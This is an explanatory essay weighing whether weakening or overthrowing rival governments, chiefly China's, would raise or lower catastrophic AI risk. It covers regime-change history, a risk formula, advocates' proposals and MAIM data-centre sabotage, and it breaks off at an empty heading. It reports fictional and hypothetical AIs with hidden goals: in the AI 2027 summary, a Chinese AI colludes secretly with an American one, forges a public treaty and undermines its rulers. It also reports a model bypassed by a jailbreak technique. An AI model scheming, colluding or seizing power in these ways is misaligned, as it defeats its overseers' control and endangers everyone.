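# Destabilizing rival governments to reduce AI risk: the arguments and the historical record

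## What destabilizing a government means and how it bears on AI risk

Destabilization is deliberate foreign action to weaken a government's hold on power, whether or not the foreign state wants to overthrow it. Alexander Downes's study *Catastrophic Success* lists 120 leaders whom other states removed between 1816 and 2008, excluding failed attempts.

States have long tried to destabilize rival governments, and some people now cite AI risk as a reason to do it. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human freedom because it escapes control, someone misuses it, or states go to war over it. Some people who take that risk seriously are especially afraid of authoritarian governments and would like democracies to weaken them from inside. Others expect the attempt to put everyone in more danger. They disagree about whether undermining a rival government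 would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

### Regimes and how foreigners remove them

A regime is the people and institutions that hold supreme power in a state. The state also includes its territory, population, army and industry, and it usually outlives the regime. The scholarly term "foreign-imposed regime change" blurs this distinction a little. Downes defines it as one government forcing or coercing the effective leader of another state out of power while that state stays formally sovereign. He admits that "regime" is a misnomer, since only one person has to be replaced. The intervener (the state that acts) may also rebuild the institutions of the target (the state it acts against), or make little effort to. It can remove the leader by threatening force, by invading, or by working openly or secretly with factions inside the target or just across its border.

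Removing a leader does not guarantee a replacement. Vietnam had Heng Samrin ready to take over when it invaded Cambodia in 1978, but Britain could find nobody suitable after it deposed the Afghan ruler Yakub Khan during the Second Anglo-Afghan War, and the throne stood empty for nine months. An intervener that kills a leader from the air, or frightens one into resigning, has no troops on the spot and so has little influence over who comes next. A gap like Afghanistan's could leave an advanced AI programme with nobody in charge for months.

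Downes compares regime change to putting new software on a machine. The hardware stays, and the new operators use it for different purposes. Britain sought this kind of change in the First World War when it demanded an end to "Prussian militarism", which would have left German strength in place but changed how Germans used it. The comparison is almost literal for AI, because a new government would inherit the chips, the data centres and probably most of the engineers. It would also inherit the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, which people can copy like any other file.

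Destabilization is a wider category than regime change. In the 1980s the United States backed the Contras, rebels against Daniel Ortega's government in Nicaragua. They helped push Ortega into the 1990 election, which he lost, but they did not overthrow him. Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26* that the case is therefore missing from a data set of 107 regime changes that Downes compiled with Jonathan Monten. American support for the UNITA rebels in Angola, who lost their war, is also missing.

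An operation is covert when its sponsor intends to stay hidden, and overt when the sponsor acknowledges it. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* similarly defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions in another country while keeping the American role hidden. Such action requires a written decision by the president. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, distinguishes it from clandestine work, which aims to conceal the act itself. A sponsor may be able to hide its role in a coup, even though the coup itself can't be hidden.

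### Four cases

A foreign government's funding of dissidents counts as destabilization if it is meant to weaken the rulers' hold on power, even if the dissidents never come close to winning. It becomes regime change only if it causes the leader to lose power. The funding is overt if it comes from a published grant programme and covert if it passes through a front company.

Broadcasting into a country is harder to classify because it depends on the broadcaster's purpose. Honest foreign news may well weaken a government that relies on censorship, but it doesn't meet the definition unless the broadcaster intends that effect. A station that urges army officers to mutiny clearly meets it. Such a station is overt if it admits who pays for it and covert if it poses as, say, an exile group's own project.

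Sabotaging a data centre differs from the other cases because the saboteurs are after a capability and may not care who governs. It is a form of preventive action, which means an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Preventive action can be covert, like malware that ruins a training run and that nobody admits to planting, or overt, like a missile strike that a president announces on television. Neither example removes anyone from office, but if saboteurs choose a data centre because it runs the surveillance that keeps a dictator in power, they are destabilizing the government too. Even if they have no such aim, the dictator will probably assume they do. American law exempts "traditional military activities" from its rules on covert action. DeVine describes these as operations under military command in a current or expected conflict where the overall American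 role is public. The exemption could cover a secret raid on a data centre, depending on who commanded it and what else was going on.

Invasion is almost necessarily overt. It counts as regime change if the invaders remove the leader and leave the state formally independent. Taking only a border province falls short of this, and annexing the whole country goes beyond it, since no sovereign state remains.

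### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. This danger comes from how developers build and supervise the systems, so a country's politics matter only indirectly, and a cautious dictatorship could be safer in this respect than a careless democracy. A new government might slow its AI programme, let inspectors in or agree on limits with rivals. It might also purge the officials who understood the programme, or take over laboratories whose safety staff have fled. A change of government in one country would also leave AI projects running in every other country, including the one that intervened, and at most could ease the race between them.

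Misuse covers anyone who uses working AI for terrible ends, such as a terrorist group designing a weapon. The form most relevant to regime change is AI-entrenched autocracy, a dictatorship that AI surveillance, propaganda and weapons have made nearly impossible to remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes how this could happen. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, and then a strike or a mutiny would achieve very little. The ruler could eventually do without even close allies, and might stay in power indefinitely. This scenario assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields like weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and that institutions such as armies have adopted it.

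If Forethought is right, outsiders may be able to help unseat a ruler before machines replace the soldiers, and perhaps never afterwards. That is a serious reason to act soon, but the same analysis also gives reasons to hold back. Forethought thinks a small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems could seize power even in an established democracy, and a country whose government has just collapsed looks easier to take over. The successor government (whoever rules once the old leader or regime has gone) also inherits the surveillance network and may find it useful. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, because plotters might rely on an AI system that only appears to share their goals and later takes power for itself.

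States might also go to war over AI. If one government expects another to gain a decisive lead, it may prefer to fight before that happens. Replacing the rival's government with a friendlier one could end the quarrel. But if the balance of power among states drives their behaviour, as the realist school of international relations holds, new leaders face the same incentives as the old ones. Ryan Grauer raises this general objection in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), a discussion of Lindsey O'Rourke's book on American regime-change operations in the Cold War. By this reasoning, a democratic China might want to lead in AI as much as the present one does. Trying to replace a government is also a hostile act, and could start the war it was meant to prevent.

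China is the main case because it is the second AI power, after the United States. The best model whose weights anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, while the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds a somewhat larger gap between the best open-weight and closed models, averaging four months since January 2026. These figures compare public releases, and laboratories may hold stronger models in private. Bringing down a government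 and settling who follows it can take much longer than three or four months. A new government in Beijing also could not recall the models Moonshot has already published. Once a model's weights are released, other organizations can host and modify it themselves, as Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* when Moonshot was preparing to release an earlier Kimi model.

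### Weighing an attempt

A change of government could therefore push each kind of risk up or down, and the attempt may fail anyway. A simple formula puts these possibilities together:

Risk after an attempt = *s* × (risk if it succeeds) + (1 − *s*) × (risk if it fails)

Risk here is the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere in the world over some fixed period, and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, meaning only that the government falls. If the government survives but is weaker, that outcome belongs in the second half of the formula, even if the intervener is pleased with it. The value of *s* depends on the target and the method. According to Grauer's summary of O'Rourke, overt operations cost more than covert ones but are more likely to work.

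The risk if the attempt succeeds is itself an average, because very different things can follow the fall of a government:

Risk if it succeeds = *c* × (risk after civil war) + (1 − *c*) × (risk after an orderly succession)

Here *c* is the chance that a successful attempt leads to civil war, in which armed factions fight over the state and perhaps nobody reliably guards the laboratories. In an orderly succession, a new authority takes over the ministries, the army and the AI programme more or less intact. Optimists about intervention have orderly succession in mind when they cite the American occupations of Japan and West Germany, which, as *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* recounts, turned wartime enemies into stable democratic allies. But even an orderly succession may not be safe, because the new leader could be a general who is keener on military AI than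 the old one was.

If the attempt fails, the old government is still in place and, unless the operation stayed secret, knows that someone tried to bring it down. O'Rourke found that states that survived an American attempt were considerably more likely to get into militarized disputes with the United States afterwards, and that their policies moved further from American preferences. A surviving government with a large AI programme might rush it or walk out of safety talks. The risk from a failed attempt also includes civil war, which O'Rourke found became more likely in targeted states, especially where the government had survived.

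An attempt helps only if the total risk is lower than the risk of leaving the government alone. Leaving it alone carries some risk, and that risk can change, since the government may entrench itself, reform, or collapse without foreign help. Even an attempt that is less risky than doing nothing might be riskier than negotiation or sabotage aimed only at AI projects.

A little algebra shows how good the odds have to be. Write *L* for the risk of leaving the government alone, *W* for the risk if the attempt succeeds and *F* for the risk if it fails. Suppose that success would be better than inaction and failure would be worse. The attempt then lowers the risk only if

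*s* > (*F* − *L*) / (*F* − *W*)

The numerator is the extra danger from failure compared with inaction. The denominator is the difference in danger between failure and success. If failure does little harm, an attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If success brings little relief, the attempt has to be nearly certain to work. If the world would be no safer after success, no value of *s* can justify trying. So two people can agree on the odds of toppling a government and still disagree about whether to try, because they expect different things from the new government if the attempt succeeds or from the old one if it fails.

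### Why past cases can mislead

Earlier cases are the obvious evidence for estimating these terms, but interveners do not choose their targets at random, which distorts any simple comparison between countries that suffered an attempt and countries that did not. Statisticians call this a selection effect. For example, schoolchildren with private maths tutors may get worse marks than their classmates even if the tutors teach well, because parents hire tutors mostly for children who are already struggling. A fair test would compare the tutored children with untutored children who were struggling just as badly.

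Like the tutored children, governments under foreign attack may have been heading for trouble anyway. Willard-Foster's *Toppling Foreign Governments* analyses 133 regime changes and argues that the central cause is the target leader's weakness at home. A vulnerable leader has reason to resist a stronger state's demands, and domestic opponents who are willing to collaborate make overthrow look easy. An intervener is therefore not necessarily to blame for all the disorder that follows. The same selection probably biases estimates of *s* upward. If interveners go after leaders who look easy to topple, their success rate will overstate the chance of toppling a secure one. According to O'Rourke, American attempts in the Cold War were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and allies of the United States, and China is not weak, a democracy or an American ally.

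Researchers can correct for some of this. Downes and Monten tested whether interveners who try to build democratic institutions get democracy. Peceny reports that the link was strong across all 6,618 cases in their data. When they compared the interventions only with cases where domestic conditions were similar, the link was no longer statistically significant. Peceny thinks they were right to trust the weaker result. But this method works only where a reasonable match exists. China, a nuclear-armed state with the world's second-strongest AI industry, has no close match among the governments that foreigners have overthrown, so any estimate for it has to rest partly on reasoning about why the earlier attempts turned out as they did.

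## The case for weakening authoritarian rivals

People who want democracies to weaken authoritarian rivals because of AI are relying, more or less openly, on four premises:

1. A dictatorship that leads the world in AI could make its rule permanent, or extend it over other countries.
2. Outsiders are able to weaken such a government.
3. Whatever comes after it would handle AI more safely.
4. The chance to act closes once AI has secured the regime.

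The first premise implies a higher *L*, the risk of leaving the government alone. The second implies a higher *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the third implies a lower *W*, the risk if it does. The fourth is a reason to act soon, because *s* may drop to almost nothing if the intervener waits too long.

None of the four premises concerns *F*, the risk if the attempt fails, but a strong enough first premise can make up for this omission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent after a successful attempt and 25 percent after a failed one. If leaving the government alone carries a 12 percent risk, the attempt needs an 87 percent chance of success to be worth making. If leaving it alone carries a 24 percent risk, a 7 percent chance is enough. Someone who thinks the world is already on course for permanent dictatorship can therefore justify an attempt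 that is very unlikely to succeed, while someone who doubts this will want to be nearly certain of success.

### How AI could lock in a dictatorship

The fullest case for the first premise is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks this could be only a year or two away, though it might take much longer. Like Forethought, Amodei expects such AI to free autocrats from relying on people who might refuse an inhumane order.

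He worries about four tools in particular. Millions or billions of armed drones could follow every citizen. AI could break into the world's computers, read everyone's messages and draw up a list of people who disagree with the government, including people who have never said so. Personal AI agents could spend years shaping what their users believe. A ruler could also ask an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", for advice on using the other three.

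The same AI could help one country dominate the rest. If a single military controlled the whole "country of geniuses", Amodei thinks its opponents would be like mice at war with humans. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would prevent this. AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. A takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. He thinks other countries' defences would work only if those countries had AI of similar power. Each generation of AI can also help design the next, so the leading country's advantage might keep growing.

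One of his arguments, the plainest form of the fourth premise, applies even without conquest. If several powers have strong AI and none can beat the others, the world might settle into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The people inside them would struggle to rise up because they would have no powerful AI of their own.

Amodei says he is describing possibilities and does not mean to imply that any of this is certain or even likely. *L* is therefore very uncertain, and an attempt that is unlikely to succeed is justified only if *L* is high.

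### What the advocates ask for

The mildest proposals are in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The company warns of automated repression in much the same terms as its chief executive, and wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. It would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by harvesting their outputs through fake accounts, and promote American AI abroad. Chips matter most, and Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

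Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go better if America is well ahead. It names political stability during economic upheaval as one of four fronts in the competition, but does not propose undermining China's stability. Its measures target an industry rather than a government's hold on power, so they don't count as destabilization, though officials in Beijing may see little difference.

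Amodei had sketched something more ambitious in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes the central passage. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the "stick", and would offer a share in AI's benefits, the "carrot", to any country that supported its strategy to promote democracy. The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain as everyone else, but the passage does not require any rival government to fall.

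Anders Corr, who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, endorses the plan and describes how it might change China. Beijing would get AI-based goods and services if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, letting citizens learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Breaking censorship for that purpose is destabilization, even if it is peaceful. Corr says the plan could work if the democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI. That would be hard, because China's best public models are only months behind. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the coalition strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as contrary to American security interests, and reports that some people privately call it "crush China".

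Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, come closer to wanting an end to Communist rule. In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024) they argued that America should win its competition with China instead of managing it. By their definition, reproduced in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, America wins when China's rulers give up trying to prevail over it in a hot or cold conflict and the Chinese people explore forms of government that don't rely on repression.

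Pottinger and Gallagher say they are not calling for "forcible regime change, subversion, or war", borrowing the historian Richard Pipes's line about letting Communism "subvert itself". Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, points out that they also call a China that resembles Taiwan politically "the only workable destination". They want to keep up the pressure because they believe Marxist-Leninist dictatorships grow more aggressive when they are comfortable and are easier to manage when they are weak. They expect higher costs for Beijing and tighter constraints on its economy to weaken the party's power and confidence. That counts as destabilization, even though they would leave the overthrow to the Chinese. Their case rests much more on Cold War history than on AI.

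In his 2026 essay, Amodei discusses equipping democracies with AI. He gives high priority to defending Ukraine and Taiwan and to helping democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He doesn't describe the operations he has in mind. They might disable a surveillance system or set party factions against each other, and either would be destabilization if the purpose was to weaken the government's hold on power.

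Amodei says he wants a coalition of democracies to be able to defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, but he doesn't call for overthrowing them. He also wants an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and mentions "an even stronger version" of that position, in which people can no longer accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. He compares this to the way the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. He presents the stronger version as a view someone could hold, and doesn't say who would remove the autocrats.

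The Hudson Institute, a conservative research group in Washington, published a more detailed programme in *China after Communism* (Yu, 2025). Yu introduces the book as preparation for a sudden collapse that he considers "not entirely unthinkable". Most of the nine chapters fit that description, covering matters like disabling biological weapons laboratories, rebuilding the financial system, shrinking the army and writing a constitution.

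The opening chapter, by an anonymous author from outside Hudson, goes further with a "Phase 0" in which American agencies would start work long before any collapse. They would use public messaging, information operations and covert influence to separate the party from the state, the army and the people. Much of this would be overt, including comedy about the absurdity of applying party doctrine to things like parking management. Covert methods would sow distrust within the party and between the party and the army. Special operations forces and the CIA would also build "surrogate networks" and train partner forces. The author reasons that a state already somewhat detached from the party is more likely to survive the party's fall.

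Bertrand (2025), an entrepreneur who writes about China, read the whole book as a plan to bring about the collapse. That is fair to Phase 0 but not to most of the other chapters, whose authors speak only for themselves. The more important weakness for AI risk is that no chapter is about AI laboratories or who would guard the model weights, although the contributors plan carefully for dangerous pathogens.

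John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump, openly favours regime change. In *When Regimes Must Change* (2026), which discusses Venezuela, Cuba and Iran, he says he thinks it can serve national security if the planning is careful. He complains that opponents cite failures such as Cuba in 1961 and ignore successes such as Germany. He sees an unusual opportunity in Iran, where the government is vulnerable and there is an opposition to work with. A year earlier, according to the Yale Daily News' *Former Trump advisor defends America's role in toppling foreign governments*, he had listed Iran first among the governments to remove, along with North Korea and Russia. His reasons included nuclear proliferation, stability in the Middle East and the war in Ukraine.

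The people most worried about AI do not call for overthrow, and the advocate who most plainly wants it is worried about other things. Corr probably comes closest to holding all four premises, and he proposes getting information past the censors.

### The coup in *AI 2027*

The most vivid account of AI bringing down the Chinese government is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the American company OpenBrain stops to fix dangerous flaws in its AI and loses its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. American cyberattacks are by then slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent.

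OpenBrain's newest model then sets out three options for the President. America could hold its AI back and let China overtake it, make a deal with China, or race until it was strong enough to crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". The last option is labelled "We win, they lose", which is how Ronald Reagan summed up his Cold War strategy. The investor Marc Andreessen has since proposed the same strategy for AI. The model warns that China might notice and go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The President chooses to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight, or that there will be time for a deal before a war turns nuclear.

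In the scenario, the Chinese government falls because of a secret deal between two AIs. DeepCent's AI secretly has its own goals and doesn't care about China. In July 2028 it offers to divide the resources of outer space with its American counterpart, and it agrees to let America replace the Chinese government with a puppet state in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. The two AIs also draft a fake peace treaty to show the public. The White House knows about the real deal, but Beijing doesn't. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread across China, the party's AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and a "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" leads to elections. Similar things happen in other countries, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by the United States.

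The coup in this plot works only because China's rulers have already lost control of their AI, so the story gives no method for removing a government whose AI is loyal. The coup also happens after both countries have superhuman AI, which fits poorly with the fourth premise. In the story, AI gives the chance to overthrow a dictatorship to whichever country has the stronger system, rather than ending that chance. An advocate who accepts this has a reason to race for the stronger system, and much less reason to destabilize anyone beforehand.

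In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compares having superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to being the only country with nuclear weapons. He argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and wouldn't need to be a "psycho" to do so, because it might make possible "a bloodless regime change". The country in second place can foresee this and has an equally strong incentive to do something drastic first, such as bombing data centres. Alexander thinks that, in the best case, the danger pushes both sides towards a deal. He describes these incentives but does not recommend regime change.

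His co-authors don't recommend it either. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a forecast, say they do not endorse many of the actions in it, and think the slowdown ending is optimistic about the technical problems. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless seem to be aiming for something like it. In July 2026 the team published a new scenario showing what it does recommend. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes this as an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In the new scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious safety work, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

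Readers in China can open the *AI 2027* website without special software, but Chinese-language reports on it left out the coup and the democratic revolution, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*.

### Does the danger come from autocracy?

The first premise assumes that dictatorship is what makes a country's AI dangerous to the world. A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, disputed Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The critic argued that authoritarianism describes how a country runs itself, and that outsiders should ask whether the country is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China are the Chinese. The worry that nobody will ever be able to overthrow the Chinese government is, strictly speaking, about its ability to defend itself rather than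 its aggression toward other countries.

China's record abroad gives the critics some support. It has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, has very few overseas bases, and last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Paul Heer, the chief East Asia analyst in American intelligence from 2007 to 2015, took a similar view in the debate that ChinaTalk covered. He believes that Beijing pursues power, influence and wealth "ruthlessly and relentlessly", but that its leaders know that imposing their system on the world would be counterproductive and ruinously expensive.

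Pottinger and Gallagher think this misreads the party. They point to its support for Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, and to a nuclear arsenal that has more than doubled since 2020. They also cite Xi Jinping's remark to Vladimir Putin in March 2023 that the two of them were driving changes unseen in a century. When Heer suggested that this was a mistranslation, they checked the recording and confirmed the Mandarin. Doshi also believes that China has global ambitions, and has written a book arguing that it has a grand strategy to displace the American order, but he thinks trying to end Communist rule is a mistake.

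A more general reply is that a country may be peaceful only because it is weak. In 1895 the United States had a small army and no overseas empire. By 1899 it had taken the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain. China has never had the kind of advantage Amodei imagines, so its past behaviour is poor evidence of how it would use one. This seems right, but it applies to any country that pulls far ahead in AI, and the United States is currently the most likely to do so.

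Amodei's argument about autocratic blocs doesn't depend on these guesses about conquest. A permanent police state ruling more than a billion people would be a catastrophe even if it never conquered another country, and Anthropic adds that China's exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. This is the most defensible version of the first premise, but it is also narrower. It mainly concerns the freedom of people in China, who would be among the first to suffer from a botched attempt to free them. Risking a nuclear war is also harder to justify for their freedom than for stopping Beijing from ruling the world.

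Amodei agrees that democracies can misuse AI too. He lists democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party but before other autocracies with large data centres and before AI companies like his own. AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government might get round the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people. He thinks some of those safeguards are already eroding. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Current Affairs is much harsher, and objects that he is giving this power to a president who "just invaded one sovereign country".

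The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how a democracy could go wrong. The American AIs answer to an Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials, including the President. The committee might eventually hand its power back to democratic institutions, or it might end democracy and rule indefinitely, and *AI 2027* presents both outcomes as plausible.

Advocates answer that the comparison still favours democracies. Courts, elections and a free press constrain a president who misuses AI, whereas the Chinese government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and faces nothing similar. This is a good answer as long as the democratic checks keep working, and Amodei is unsure that they will.

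Anthropic also cites figures suggesting that Chinese laboratories are more careless. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In an American government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are relevant to the risk of accidents and terrorism, but they don't show that dictatorship causes the carelessness. Anthropic itself expects a close race to push companies in both countries into releasing models without proper precautions, and a democratic China would start with the same laboratories and competitors.

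Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", and this concentration of control may explain the danger better than autocracy does. If so, dictatorship is the worst case of a wider problem, and weakening a dictatorship from abroad could make that problem worse at home. In *AI 2027*, the American model can run influence campaigns that are cheaper, more effective and harder to trace than the CIA's. An agency that used such a system to divide a foreign ruling party could also use it to influence its own country's voters.

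## The case for acting against AI projects and leaving governments alone

If the danger comes from a very powerful AI system and the few people who control it, a rival's AI project is a more natural target than its government. Outsiders can act against chips, data centres and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) without taking a view on who should rule. By this logic, a reckless project in a democracy is also a fair target, and outsiders should leave a dictatorship with modest AI alone.

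Acting against a project makes *c*, the chance in the earlier formula that success leads to civil war, much smaller. No leader has to be replaced, and the same officials continue to guard the model weights. The benefit is also smaller, because the government keeps its engineers and its ambitions. A successful attack only delays the government's work on AI, and the attacker may have to repeat it.

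### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known version of this idea. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

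They see two reasons for a rival to step in. The project might give one state weapons that no other state can match, or it might produce an AI that nobody controls. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. A data centre that only runs a public chatbot shouldn't provoke a rival to act.

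The response is meant to escalate in steps. A worried state begins with espionage and moves on to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply are among the last steps. Each step should warn the other side and leave it time to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is credible because AI projects are vulnerable. The data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that knows this may not try for dominance. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organization, suggests that the threat alone could be enough to deter it. To keep the arrangement stable, states would discuss which activities they will not tolerate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals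 verify what happens inside them.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would hit back. MAIM works differently, because the blow has to come before the rival's project succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, helps explain why. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the cost of the nuclear war that follows if it doesn't, and *I* a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth at least

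(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Suppose that *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. For the strike to be worthwhile, the prize has to be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of working, and 910 if it has a 10 percent chance. It is therefore sensible to wait when the enemy can probably retaliate. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, waiting does not offer the same safety, because a leader who succeeds dominates the other side completely and a leader who loses control of the AI ruins both.

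Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organization RAND doubt that MAIM would deter a determined state. Such a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or suffered sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it assumes that deterrence has already failed.

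### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that people often conflate. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that sabotage, or the fear of it, will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the view that slow, joint progress under threat of sabotage is the safest likely path, so people should try to bring it about. Someone could easily accept the forecast but dread the outcome.

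Delaney imagines the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, though the reasoning works for any pair of rivals. The forecast needs three premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
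3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The same figures give a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). A war would be most likely to start in that case, though it would not be certain. That case is two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for.

All three premises can be disputed. Against the first, Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and dozens of surviving warheads might be enough to retaliate. The second is weaker if China thinks it can catch up quickly. In an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer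 that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one. The third depends on whether American leaders could present a slowdown as something other than surrender.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one that America dominates. Delaney argues that a supporter of MAIM should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in, while an opponent should harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation. The advice to supporters is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

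Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either power would attack. They argue that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, which policymakers may dismiss as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a war with a nuclear-armed state over something that looks harmless. They allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

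In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Obama, had called for US drills to prepare for advances in Chinese AI, with strikes on data centres among the options. Drills fall well short of an attack, but Chinese planners who read about them would have to assume that the threat was real.

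### Export controls

Governments can also hold back a rival's AI with export controls. Like sabotage, these target the means of building AI and leave the rulers in place, but they are non-violent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating AI chips much like the materials for weapons of mass destruction, by tracking them and restricting who can have them. Export controls apply continuously, so nobody has to judge when a project becomes dangerous, and the state that imposes them can lift them as part of a deal.

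Chip controls are also blunt, because a shortage of chips affects hospitals and banks as well as laboratories. It also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. Clever engineering can make up for part of the shortage. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for their best models. Despite the controls, China's best public models are only months behind American ones.

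More effective controls might make Chinese sabotage more likely. If Delaney is right that China will hold off from sabotage as long as it expects to catch up, a shortage of computing power that ends this hope also removes a reason for restraint. The longer lead that Anthropic wants could make American data centres more tempting targets. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

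### Knowing when a project crosses the line

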